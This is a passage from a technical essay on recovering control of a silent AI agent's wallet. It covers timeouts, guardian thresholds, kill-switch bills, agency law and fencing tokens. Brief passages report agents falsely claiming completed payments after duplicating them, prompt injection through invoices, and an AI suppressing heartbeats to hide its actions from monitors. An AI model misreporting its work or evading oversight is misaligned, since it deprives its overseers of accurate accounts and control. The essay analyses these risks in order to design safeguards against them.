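Marcus can tolerate mistaking a live agent for a dead one because the mistake does little harm. If the agent is still alive, its next progress report creates a new lease. The documentation describes the worst outcome as a task that briefly appears unassigned. This may be optimistic, because in the documentation's own example another agent takes over the task about five seconds after the first one loses it, and both could then be working on it. Still, duplicate code is much easier to sort out than a wallet controlled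 by the wrong person.

The documentation also describes a fault in the monitor. If the server starts the monitor too early, the monitor attaches to a part of the program that never runs, and no lease expires. A failed monitor can therefore hide an agent's death, as well as wrongly suggest that a working agent has died. Marcus avoids this fault by starting the monitor when the first agent asks for work.

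### Stray losses and shared outages

How many missed heartbeats should worry the director depends on why heartbeats go missing. Take the invoice agent's 8,760 heartbeats a year and assume, as an invented figure, that each has a 1% chance of getting lost, whatever happens to the others. A run of k misses starts when one heartbeat arrives and the next k don't:

runs per year = 8,760 × 0.99 × 0.01^k

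This gives two misses in a row about 0.87 times a year, or once every 14 months, and three in a row about 0.009 times a year, or once every 115 years. On these assumptions, a four-hour timeout would hardly ever trigger by mistake, and a 72-hour timeout would be far too cautious.

The assumption that losses are independent is weak. One three-hour outage a year at the hosting company would cause about 115 times as many runs of three consecutive misses as stray losses do.

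In practice, lost heartbeats cluster. For a week in 2004, Hayashibara and colleagues sent about ten heartbeats a second from Switzerland to Japan. Of 5,845,712 heartbeats, 23,191 (about 0.4%) never arrived. Independent losses would have produced about 23,100 separate gaps, but there were 814, with an average length of 28 heartbeats. The longest was 1,093 heartbeats, or nearly two minutes, although neither computer failed during the test. One old internet link isn't enough to estimate loss rates for today's agents, but a shared cause, such as a broken cable or an overloaded router, can still block many heartbeats in a row.

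A single two-minute fault caused all 1,093 missed heartbeats, so they should not be counted as 1,093 separate signs that the sender was dead. More frequent heartbeats therefore help less than they appear to. The director should judge a silence by how long it has lasted and whether other systems failed at the same time.

### Independent watchers

One way to find out whether the fault lies with the agent or the observer is to add more observers. If three watchers monitor the agent and any two must agree before recovery can start, one failed monitor can't cause a takeover. Suppose each watcher wrongly reports a failure 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are wrong together is:

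3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

If three watchers each have a 1% chance of wrongly reporting that the agent is silent, and their errors are independent, requiring two of them to agree reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 0.03%. Requiring all three to agree would reduce it to one in a million, but one offline watcher could then block a recovery the company needed.

Agent 911, a small hackathon project, tried this arrangement on a test network. The project's page, ETHGlobal's *Agent-911*, describes three watchdog programs on separate network nodes that each sign a statement when they find the agent's heartbeat out of date. A coordinator sends the statements to a smart contract, which confirms the failure if two of the three signatures are valid. Anyone can then trigger a rescue, but the agent's money can go only to a safe address that its owner chose beforehand. The developers report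 that the money reached that address about 20 seconds after they killed the agent.

However, all three watchdogs read the same heartbeat file. If the agent is working but can't write to the file, every watchdog reads an old heartbeat and signs. Running the watchdogs on separate nodes protects against one of them crashing, but not against a fault in the shared file. If that file failed 1% of the time, the group would be wrong at least 1% of the time, and the improvement to 0.03% would disappear. A demonstration that kills the agent can't reveal this weakness, because the file then correctly shows that the agent has stopped.

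Watchers are more useful if they look at different things. In *HearthNet* (2026), a design for AI agents that run a smart home, a supervising agent marks another as unresponsive after two missed heartbeats. Separately, the service that passes messages between the agents reports unexpected disconnections. An agent that is silent but still connected probably has a different problem from one that has dropped off the network. For the invoice agent, one watcher could read the heartbeats through its own connection to the blockchain, another could contact the server from a different company's network, and a third could check whether approved invoices were getting paid.

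### Choosing a timeout

However good the signals are, the company still has to decide how long to wait. It can estimate this from the cost of each kind of mistake. All the inputs below are invented:

- The agent has 12 harmless silences a year. Their lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 8 hours, so the chance that one lasts longer than T hours is e^(−T/8).
- A wrongful takeover costs $5,000 in lost work, legal advice and repairs.
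- The agent really fails twice a year, and each failure costs $50 an hour until the takeover.

If the director takes over as soon as the timeout ends, the yearly cost is:

C(T) = 12 × $5,000 × e^(−T/8) + 2 × $50 × T = 60,000e^(−T/8) + 100T

The first term falls as the timeout gets longer and the second rises. The cost is lowest where one more hour of waiting saves as much as it costs:

7,500e^(−T/8) = 100, so T = 8 × ln 75 ≈ 34.5 hours

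| Timeout | Wrongful takeovers a year | Their cost | Cost of waiting after real failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2.7 | $13,390 | $1,200 | $14,590 |
| 24 hours | 0.6 | $2,990 | $2,400 | $5,390 |
| 34.5 hours | 0.16 | $800 | $3,450 | $4,250 |
| 48 hours | 0.03 | $150 | $4,800 | $4,950 |
| 72 hours | 0.001 | $10 | $7,200 | $7,210 |

A timeout that is too long costs less here than one that is too short. A 72-hour timeout costs about $3,000 a year more than the best choice, while a 12-hour timeout costs over $10,000 more. A company that is unsure of its figures should therefore choose a longer timeout than the formula gives.

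The average length of harmless silences affects the best timeout more than the cost of a wrongful takeover does. If a wrongful takeover cost $50,000 instead of $5,000, the best timeout would rise to 53 hours. Doubling the average silence to 16 hours, at the original $5,000, would raise it to 58. The 72-hour timeout in the original example would be right if harmless silences averaged about 22 hours, which is plausible for a small company where nobody repairs servers at weekends.

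The exponential distribution may also understate how often very long harmless silences occur. Suppose the company also shuts its office, and the agent's server with it, for 60 hours over one holiday each year. Any timeout shorter than 60 hours would then cause an extra wrongful takeover, raising the cost of a 34.5-hour timeout to $9,250. A timeout just over 60 hours would cost about $6,000. If the company announced the shutdown in advance so that the contract didn't count those hours, the cost would return to $4,250.

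The calculation changes more sharply when a failure causes a sudden loss instead of a steady one. The best timeout is then just before the deadline, rather than where two gradual costs balance. Suppose a silent agent costs nothing for the first 24 hours, but then a supplier cancels a contract and the company loses $10,000. Two failures a year would cost $20,000 if the takeover came too late. A 23-hour timeout, which leaves the director an hour to pay, avoids that loss and costs about $3,400 a year in wrongful takeovers.

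If the supplier cancels after six hours, a five-hour timeout would meet the deadline, but wrongful takeovers would cost about $32,000 a year, more than the $20,000 it would save. The company would do better to accept the loss and keep a long timeout. The break-even timeout is 8 × ln 3, or about 8.8 hours, and any shorter timeout would cost more than it saved. If a thief could empty the wallet within a minute of silencing the agent, no timeout would be short enough, and only a spending limit would reduce the loss.

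A full takeover is the wrong response to a six-hour deadline, but a smaller power might work. The company could let the director pay that one supplier after five hours of silence, without touching the agent's key. If using this power needlessly cost $100 in staff time, 12 harmless silences a year would cost 12 × $100 × e^(−5/8), or about $640. The director could still wait a day and a half before taking control of the whole wallet.

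## Who should be nominated, and with what authority

A timeout sets how soon a nominee can take over, but the safety of the $50,000 also depends on who receives it. The company should ask how quickly a nominee can respond, whether it can diagnose a silent agent and handle money, how independent it is of the deployer (whoever set the agent up and runs it), and what it would gain from taking over.

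### The candidates

The table applies these questions to the invoice agent. The answers are judgements, not test results.

| Nominee | Availability | Competence | Independence from the deployer | Gain from a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer | Office hours, unless it pays for cover | Knows the agent best | None | Large if the money belongs to others |
| One trusted person | Poor during illness or travel | Rarely good at both servers and accounts | Depends on the person | Sole control of the money |
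| A group with a threshold | High if members aren't all away at once | Can combine skills | As good as its members' | A share, if enough members collude |
| A professional custodian | Round the clock, if the contract requires it | Good with keys, weaker on the agent's work | Fairly high, though the deployer may pay it | Fees |
| A DAO | Slow, because members have to vote | Uneven | High, unless the deployer holds many votes | Money for its treasury |
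| Another agent | Seconds, unless the same fault stops both | Good at routine checks, easy to mislead | None if the deployer runs both | More resources for its own task |

In the invoice example, the company is both the principal and the deployer, so it can reasonably nominate one of its own directors. If a firm runs the agent for 20 shops and the wallet holds their money, the shops should choose a nominee who has no access to the server. The firm controls the server, so it could switch the agent off, wait 72 hours and claim the wallet without breaking any rule in the contract. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises a similar question about AI built into business software, which either the vendor or the customer's chief information officer might have the power to shut down.

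A deployer may also be less competent than it seems. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Taking over from an agent is harder than shutting it down, because the nominee has to carry on its work.

A single trusted person is easy to appoint, but one illness can leave the company without a nominee. The finance director understands payments but would need an engineer to tell her whether the server had crashed. She may also approve invoices. If she alone controls the wallet too, the same person approves payments and makes them, which removes a basic protection against fraud.

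A professional custodian, a business that holds assets or keys for clients, can keep staff on duty all night and carry insurance. But if the company paid it 10% of whatever it recovered, the custodian would make $5,000 from taking over the invoice agent, even if the agent was working properly. A flat monthly fee avoids this, but then the custodian gains nothing by responding quickly, so the contract should include a penalty for missing a deadline.

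A DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) is a group whose members control shared money by voting, usually with votes in proportion to the tokens they hold. It is a suitable nominee for an agent whose money already belongs to such a group. For the invoice agent, a three-day vote after a 72-hour timeout would leave suppliers unpaid for six days. Votes may also be for sale. If a majority of the votes cast would cost $30,000, somebody could buy them and take the $50,000, making a $20,000 profit.

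A second agent could serve as the nominee and respond at any hour, but an outage at a shared model provider would stop both agents, and an invoice containing hidden instructions might mislead both. Agents can also misread silence badly, as the two OpenClaw agents reportedly did when their user was asleep. That second agent would also need a nominee, and the chain has to end with a person. The second agent would be more useful if it only restarted the first, alerted people and froze payments, and left humans to decide on a takeover.

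A group is usually the best choice for an account like this one. The company could appoint the finance director, another director, an engineer, its outside accountant and a custodian. Together they have the necessary skills, and two of them don't work for the company.

### How many of five should have to agree

Suppose each of the five guardians is reachable on a given day with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If the contract requires three signatures, the chance of reaching enough guardians is:

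10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.07290 + 0.32805 + 0.59049 ≈ 0.991

The terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five guardians are reachable. The last column of the table adds a second invented assumption, that each guardian has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest.

| Signatures required | Chance that enough are reachable | Guardians who must collude to seize the wallet | Guardians who can block a takeover | Chance that enough are dishonest to seize it |
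|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 1 | 5 | 22.6% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 2 | 4 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 3 | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 4 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% |

Requiring all five guardians to sign makes theft very unlikely, but the company couldn't recover the wallet on two days in five, and any one guardian could refuse to sign unless paid. Requiring three is a good compromise, because it would take three dishonest guardians to seize the wallet or to block a recovery.

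Requiring four signatures instead of three makes recovery much less likely on a single day, but guardians can sign on different days. If each guardian's availability is independent from one day to the next, the chance of reaching a given guardian at least once in two days is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. The chance of reaching at least four is then 99.9%. A company that can wait an extra day could therefore require four signatures. Waiting helps when guardians are travelling or asleep, but not when they have lost their keys.

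Both figures get worse when one cause can affect several guardians at once. If an office closure makes all five guardians unreachable on 5% of days, a group that needs three signatures is available at most 95% of the time, or about 94% after counting ordinary absences. Similarly, if three guardians report to the same manager, a thief may need to corrupt only that manager.

The guardians can act only once the agent is silent, but this gives less protection if one of them is the engineer who runs the agent's server. The engineer could stop the heartbeats, and two accomplices could supply the other signatures. The company might let the engineer advise the guardians without holding a key.

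### When guardians compete

Hostile guardians can block a recovery even when the wallet gives its owner time to cancel one. Zellic's *Guardians could prevent account recovery*, part of the security firm's audit of a recovery module by the wallet developer Biconomy, considers an owner who has lost access when enough guardians to meet the threshold have turned hostile. The original code let a new recovery request replace a pending one, so the hostile guardians could keep submitting requests and restart the security delay each time, and no recovery would ever finish. If enough honest guardians remained to meet the threshold, they could contest the account by submitting their own requests.

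Biconomy changed the code so that nobody could replace a pending request. That prevented endless delay, but the first group to submit would now win, since the owner had no key to cancel with. Zellic found no strong reason to prefer either rule, because it was hard to estimate how likely each situation was.

Zellic calls these scenarios unlikely. They require hostile guardians to act while the owner has no access, since an owner with access could cancel the request and remove them. Dead man's switch recovery begins in that situation, because the guardians act when the agent is silent, and a crashed agent can't cancel a request. The company should therefore let someone who is neither the agent nor a guardian cancel requests, such as the chair of its board.

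Setting the threshold above half the number of guardians also prevents the race, because two separate groups can't both meet it. If there are five guardians and the threshold is two, an honest pair and a hostile pair could each submit a request. If the threshold is three, three hostile guardians could still take the wallet, but the other two would be too few to submit a competing request.

### Limits on what the nominee can do

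It is easier to choose honest guardians if a dishonest one would gain less from the position. In the simplest designs, a guardian who takes over gets everything the agent had. The contract can instead release power in stages.

Freezing the wallet should come first. Speed matters more than agreement at this step, so the company could let any one of the five guardians freeze the wallet once the agent has missed a day of heartbeats. At least one guardian is reachable 99.999% of the time. Spending could require three signatures. A single hostile guardian could use a freeze to hold up the suppliers' payments, so it should expire after 24 hours unless two other guardians extend it, and the same guardian shouldn't be able to start another immediately.

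After the takeover, the nominee has to pay overdue bills but seldom needs to move the whole balance quickly, because the contract has already disabled the agent's key. The contract could allow payments of up to $2,000 a day to registered suppliers and delay larger payments, and payments to anyone else, by seven days so that the chair could veto them. If the chair checks the record every three days, a dishonest group could send at most $6,000 before the chair noticed, and only to suppliers the company already knew. Without these limits, the group could take the full $50,000 at once.

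The delay would be a nuisance if a legitimate $8,000 invoice was already overdue. The company could exempt invoices it approved before the silence began, as long as the contract records each one and its amount.

The public record of a takeover doesn't explain why it happened, so the contract could require the nominee to publish a fingerprint of a signed statement that gives the evidence of failure and the guardians' reasons. The statement can stay private, because it may name suppliers. If the nominee later changes the story, the company can check the new version against the fingerprint. A record like this deters only people the company can identify and pursue, which is a reason to prefer named guardians to anonymous ones.

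The contract can also back up a caretaker's duty to return control by giving the nominee's power an end date, such as 14 days after the takeover. The wallet should then freeze until the chair either approves a new key for the agent or gives the nominee more time. Automatically returning control to the agent's old key would be dangerous, because a thief may have copied it. Before the chair approves a new key, the agent could show that it works by paying a $1 test invoice. This arrangement relies heavily on the chair, who would need a deputy.

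### Who may replace the nominee

People leave companies and custodians close, so somebody must be able to change the list of guardians. The agent shouldn't be able to do this alone, because a thief with its key could then remove the guardians who are supposed to recover the wallet. The agent shouldn't control ERC-8181's recovery settings for the same reason.

Letting the nominee alone decide who holds the role creates a different danger. A finance director could pass the role to a friend, or sell it, and the company might learn of the change only when the new holder claimed the wallet. A hostile buyer would pay for the role in advance and wait for the next long outage. The principal, who seems the natural choice, could displace the agent the next time it goes silent if allowed to appoint itself at any time. That would defeat the purpose of a design like ERC-8181 that keeps owners out.

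For the invoice agent, the company could require its board and three of the existing guardians to approve any change to the list of guardians. The change would take effect after seven days, with notice to every guardian, including any being removed. No change should take effect while the agent is silent or a challenge is open. Otherwise, a group that was one signature short could add an accomplice as a guardian during a recovery.

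The agent doesn't need a vote under this rule, though an agent that holds money for the public might have one so that its deployer couldn't quietly fill the group with employees. If the agent did have a vote, the rules would need a way to proceed without it, since a silent agent can't approve anything. Recovery can also fail if too few guardians remain to give two approvals, so the company should replace each guardian as soon as they leave.

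### Control and legal authority

The wallet's code determines whose signature works, but not who has a legal right to sign. A finance director who resigns may still be able to claim the wallet with her key, although she no longer has any right to act for the company. A court-appointed liquidator would have full legal authority over the money but no key.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap on the agent's side. Current protocols can establish that an AI agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether somebody validly granted the authority it used.

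Agency law covers people (agents) who act on behalf of others (principals). The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of this law in the US, generally lets a principal withdraw an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to, though the principal may then owe damages. The main exception is a power held as security, such as a lender's power to sell property if a borrower doesn't pay. Authority can also end on terms the two sides agreed in advance. But a third party who reasonably believes that the authority continues may still be able to hold the principal to a deal, so if the company withdraws the director's authority, it should tell its bank and suppliers as well as her.

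When an individual principal dies, the nominee's authority to act as their agent ends once the nominee learns of the death. Suppose a sole trader sets up the invoice agent, nominates her brother and dies. The contract will still accept his key after 72 silent hours, but he will have no authority to act for her once he knows she has died. A durable power of attorney wouldn't help, because it survives the loss of mental capacity but not death. She would have had to cover the wallet in her will or place it in a trust with her brother as trustee. A company doesn't have this problem when a director dies, because the company is the principal and continues to exist.

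These rules fit the human nominee well but the AI badly. The Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense and has no authority of its own to lose. Silence has no fixed legal effect either, so a human agent who stops reporting doesn't automatically lose their authority after 72 hours. The timeout has legal force only if the company writes it into its agreement with the nominee, and that agreement should match the code. If the code allows a takeover after 72 hours and the agreement requires 96, a director who claims the wallet as soon as the code allows will control it for a day without the right to do so.

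Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) to connect the legal and technical sides. A registry would list each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons. Machine-readable contracts would govern the system, and software would check each act against them as it happened. They treat revocation as ending the agent's authority and call it "the legal kill switch".

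For the invoice agent, this would separate the authority to pay from the key that signs. Once the company revoked the authority, a payment should fail the check even if a thief still had the key. The company could also agree in advance that 72 hours of silence would end the agent's authority and start the nominee's. But every payment would have to pass the check before any money moved. If the wallet accepted any valid signature without the check, the company would have a legal claim against the thief after revocation, but the payment would still go through.

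AULA is a proposal, and it lists a threat model, a legislative basis and empirical validation among its open questions. It also lists participants who stay outside the framework as a limitation. A supplier or a thief who never joined the registry would be an example.

### Who answers for the agent's acts

A company would have difficulty blaming the software if a silent agent paid a fraudulent invoice or let bills go overdue. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal in 2024 rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also cite *Mobley v Workday*, in which a US court in 2024 allowed a claim to proceed that the supplier of an AI tool for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. A firm that runs agents for others may therefore also face claims.

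They also argue that a deployer can't escape liability by saying that its agent's behaviour was unpredictable. The legal test is whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and published incidents have made unauthorised acts by AI agents foreseeable. On this view, no responsible director could approve such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. Ignoring an alert makes the company's position even harder to defend. If the director received one at 11:00 on Monday and did nothing until Thursday, a supplier who lost money on Wednesday could argue that she had two days to prevent the loss.

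After the takeover, the nominee acts for the company, which generally has to honour what she does within her authority. If she pays herself or exceeds that authority, the company can pursue her, and she may be personally liable to a supplier she misled. It is less clear who is liable when she makes an honest mistake, such as leaving an old key active so that an invoice gets paid twice. The agreement should say who bears that loss, because few people will accept the role if they might owe $50,000 for a mistake. A custodian often tries to limit its liability, perhaps to a year's fees, so the company should compare that limit with the wallet's balance.

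Whether deployers should be liable even when they weren't at fault is still unsettled. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could deter people from using agents unless they have practical ways to manage and insure the risk.

### What lawmakers have proposed

US lawmakers' 2026 proposals concern stopping or controlling AI. As far as the published text and descriptions show, none treats an agent's silence as a reason to act or names a person to take over its assets.

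The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. It covers a company only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The developer of the invoice agent's underlying model might meet these tests, but the company that uses the agent to pay its suppliers would not.

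The bill would require developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

Covered incidents include an AI system hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism. An agent that suppressed its heartbeats to act unseen might qualify, but one that had simply crashed would not. Under the provision closest to naming a successor, the Secretary would consider moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI, which would replace the software but not give anyone the key to a wallet.

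If an order under the bill led the developer to shut down the model, the invoice agent would stop approving invoices, and so would any nominated agent running on the same model. The developer would have to notify operators and users where practicable, so the finance director might learn why the agent stopped. The company would then use dead man's switch recovery to regain control of the money.

Reps. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If that doesn't happen, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. Lau, Frame and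 colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the direction of the Democrats' AI policy is still unclear.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is closer to the everyday management of agents. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), it would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for listing an organisation's agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them and revoking their access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to adopt these safeguards. An inventory that identifies each agent's operator would help a nominee find out whom to call, but Gottheimer's summary doesn't mention a successor.

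It is unclear whether or when the bill was formally introduced. Gottheimer's office dates the introduction to 9 September and ITPro to 15 September, but WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), from 16 September, lists it among bills that sponsors had announced but not formally introduced.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy would leave the switch with the developer rather than the government. He tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul objected that the mandate was so broad it could cover search engines and medical software. ITPro reports that Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill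 of the same name on 24 September.

California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September that sets up an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide. According to The Indian Express (2026), the panel must consider a kill switch for advanced AI, so the order doesn't yet require one. Nearly two years earlier, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a nominee. For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets people monitor the system for malfunctions and halt it safely. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An unexplained silence could count as a malfunction that they would have to watch for. But the Act doesn't say who should receive an agent's keys or money if the agent never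 comes back.

The high-risk duties also won't apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most AI agents fall under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk, and that the Act's approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems designed to run largely without people. An agent that only pays a company's invoices would probably fall outside the high-risk categories, which cover uses such as education and the administration of justice. Its owner would then have no duty under Article 26 to assign anyone to oversee it.

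## When recovery fires wrongly

A well-chosen nominee who follows every rule can still take control of a working agent. Suppose the invoice agent has its original 72-hour timeout and no challenge. It pays most suppliers from the wallet, but two accept only bank transfers, so the company has also given it a password for an online payment service that draws on the company's bank account.

- Monday, 09:00: the last heartbeat arrives.
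- Monday, 09:20: a network failure cuts the agent's region off from the rest of the internet. The server keeps running. Over the next three days the agent approves six invoices that it had already received, worth $9,000, and queues the payments.
- Thursday, 09:30: the finance director claims the wallet, and the contract replaces the agent's key with hers.
- Thursday, 11:00: she finishes paying the six invoices, four from the wallet ($6,000) and two from the company's bank ($3,000).
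- Thursday, 12:00: the network returns. The agent has no record of the takeover and sends all six payments.

The wallet rejects four of the payments because the agent's key no longer works there. But nobody has told the payment service about the takeover. The agent's password is still correct, so the service sends the other $3,000 a second time.

### What the mistake costs

The director could have checked the payment service's records before paying, but that doesn't always prevent a duplicate payment. Suppose the agent had sent one transfer at 09:19 on Monday and a fault at the service delayed it until Friday. On Thursday, the records would look the same as if the agent had never sent it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking alone can't prevent such duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress.

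Li also tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs on simulated services. The leading models repeated a request in 0.5% of runs when it had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, because they checked first, but in 56% when the request was still in progress. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so the director can't rely on the agent's account of what it paid.

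The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a reference that the sender attaches to a request and reuses on every retry so that the service carries out the request only once. When every service in Li's test accepted these keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. An agent restored from a saved state is prone to the same error. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) saw a repeated payment in all ten trials.

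For a takeover, the best reference is one that the director and the agent can each work out without contacting the other, such as the supplier's number followed by the invoice number. The director would also have to pay through the same service as the agent, because her bank would have no record of a reference the agent gave to another service. That service has to require a reference. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a checkout interface that makes it optional, so a repeated request could produce a second payment and a second order.

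The director may also break agreements that she doesn't know about. Say a seventh invoice, for $1,500, is overdue because the agent and the supplier agreed to wait until some missing goods arrived. That agreement is in the agent's memory, so the director sees only an overdue bill. She pays it from the wallet, and the company loses its leverage over the supplier. After noon, the agent promises other suppliers payments that it can no longer make.

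If the human assumes that the silent server is broken and cancels its rental, she deletes everything the agent has recorded since its last backup. If the agent's key exists only in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on that server, she also destroys the key, and any other account that only this key can open stays locked.

The largest possible loss is the $42,500 still in the wallet. The director could keep it, and the blockchain would show the same valid takeover as it would if she were honest. The ERC-8181 functions that Antoine quotes include one to trigger a recovery but none to undo it.

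### Two controllers at once

From noon on Thursday, the agent and the director are both giving orders. Programs that share files can have the same problem. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that obtains a lock, a temporary exclusive right to change a file, and then pauses until after the lock expires. Another program gets the lock and changes the file. The first program then resumes and overwrites the change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says more generally that when a lease expires, a scheduler can give the work to someone else, but the previous holder can still act.

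The remedy is a number that rises with each change of control, usually called a fencing token. Every order carries the number that was current when the controller issued it, and whatever carries out the order compares the two:

ε_q ≠ Epoch_t ⇒ Deny(q)

Here ε_q is the number on request q, and Epoch_t is the current number at the time of the check. The notation comes from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), where the number increases whenever an agent's authority changes, even if the same agent stays in control. Under that rule, a payment the agent queued before the company cut the agent's spending limit would also fail.

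If the number was 7 before the outage, the takeover raises it to 8. The wallet then rejects the agent's queued payments because they are still marked 7.

Replacing the agent's key also has this effect at the wallet, but the number is still needed if the company returns control on Friday and lets the agent use its old key. The queued payments carry valid signatures from that key, so the wallet would accept them if it didn't also check the number. The current number is now 9, so the wallet still rejects the payments marked 7.

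The wallet has to confirm both that a payment order carries the current number and that the current controller's key signed it. The number alone isn't enough because anyone can read it from a public contract, so a displaced agent could mark a new payment order with an 8.

The numbers must also come from a single source. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) warns that if two authorities can each declare themselves current, exclusive control has already failed. A single wallet contract avoids this because the blockchain puts all claims in one sequence. The paper also recommends checking the number at the last trusted point before an instruction takes effect, since an earlier check can be out of date by the time the money moves.

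| Where the agent's order goes | What the recipient checks | What happens after the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| The wallet contract | Key and number | The wallet refuses it |
| A company gateway that holds the service's password | Key and number | The order never reaches the service |
| The payment service directly | Password | The service pays |
| A supplier, by email | Usually nothing | The supplier may rely on it |

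Fencing works only if every component takes part, according to Hazelcast's *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!*, and the company can't make an outside payment service read its wallet contract. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that access tokens can stay valid long after the reasons for issuing them have changed, because the services that accept them usually have no direct way to check with the issuer. Some tokens work only with a private key, which stops a thief who has copied just the token but doesn't stop a returning agent that has both.

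The company can run a small program, called a gateway, between the agent and the service. The agent never receives the password. It sends signed orders to the gateway, which checks them against the wallet contract and forwards only the current ones. Without a gateway, the director should change the password before she pays anything.

*ERC-8269*, a draft Ethereum standard, would make such changes easier. When an agent moves to a new machine, its owner issues new credentials for that machine, under a lease with an end date, rather than transferring the old ones. The director could then cancel one machine's access without affecting the others, although each service would still have to honour the cancellation.

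If a human restores the agent from a backup on a new server and the original then comes back, both copies may hold the same credentials. *ERC-8380* (Fatonie, Firdani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a credential that works for a single specified action. If both copies try to pay the same invoice with it, the smart contract carries out whichever request arrives first and rejects the other with an error that reveals the collision. The contract can't identify the rightful copy. If the original must take precedence, *ERC-8380* advises keeping the secret in protected hardware, outside the memory that a copy would inherit.

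### GitHub, October 2018

GitHub, which hosts software code, keeps much of its data in databases at several sites. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), maintenance work at 22:52 UTC cut the connection between its main East Coast data centre and a nearby network hub for 43 seconds. Copies of Orchestrator, the program that manages the databases, were running at several sites. Those outside the cut-off data centre formed a majority and began making the West Coast databases the primary ones, which accept changes.

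When the connection returned, GitHub's applications started writing to the West Coast. But the East Coast databases held a few seconds of changes that had never reached the West Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest groups of databases. Each site now had data that the other lacked, so engineers couldn't safely switch back.

The West Coast databases had been accepting changes for nearly 40 minutes by the time the engineers were working out how to restore the East Coast. They chose to keep that data and rebuild the East Coast databases, partly from backups, which took hours. Meanwhile, East Coast applications had to send their changes across the country, which made the service unusable for many people. GitHub was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the break in the connection.

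Orchestrator had worked as configured, but the applications couldn't support the arrangement it produced. GitHub then decided to bar it from moving primary databases between regions. Recovery through a nominee can fail in the same way if the nominee gains control of a wallet but can't run the payments.

A fencing token alone wouldn't have solved GitHub's problem, because it stops an old controller from making new changes but doesn't pass on the ones already made. GitHub could recover those changes because it had saved the East Coast logs. Nine days later, its engineers were still sorting through the logs and had found that users had repeated some of the missing changes. GitHub reported no loss of user data, though about 200,000 automatic notifications to other software expired in the queue.

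### Voyager 2, April 1978

The spacecraft Voyager 2 has two identical radio receivers, and *Voyager Telecommunications*, by Ludwig and Taylor, explains that only one is on at a time. If no command arrived from Earth for a set period, a command-loss timer switched to the other receiver, on the assumption that the active one had failed. In April 1978 the ground team neglected to send a command in time, so the timer switched the craft from a working receiver to a backup that turned out to be faulty.

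The main receiver then failed completely, leaving the mission with the faulty one. *Voyager Mission Telecommunication Firsts* describes the fault as a short circuit that narrowed the range of frequencies the receiver could lock on to, so much that ordinary temperature changes could shift that range by more than its own width. Engineers still found a way to keep sending it every kind of command. They had to develop the procedures in a hurry, and NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1993) records that the laboratory they needed had closed after the launch.

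The timer measured whether commands arrived, so it ran out the same way whether the receiver had broken or the ground team had sent nothing. An invoice agent's contract has the same limitation. The backup's fault is also a reason to test a nominee's key before anyone needs it, and the closed laboratory shows why a test copy of the wallet should be kept for as long as the agent runs.

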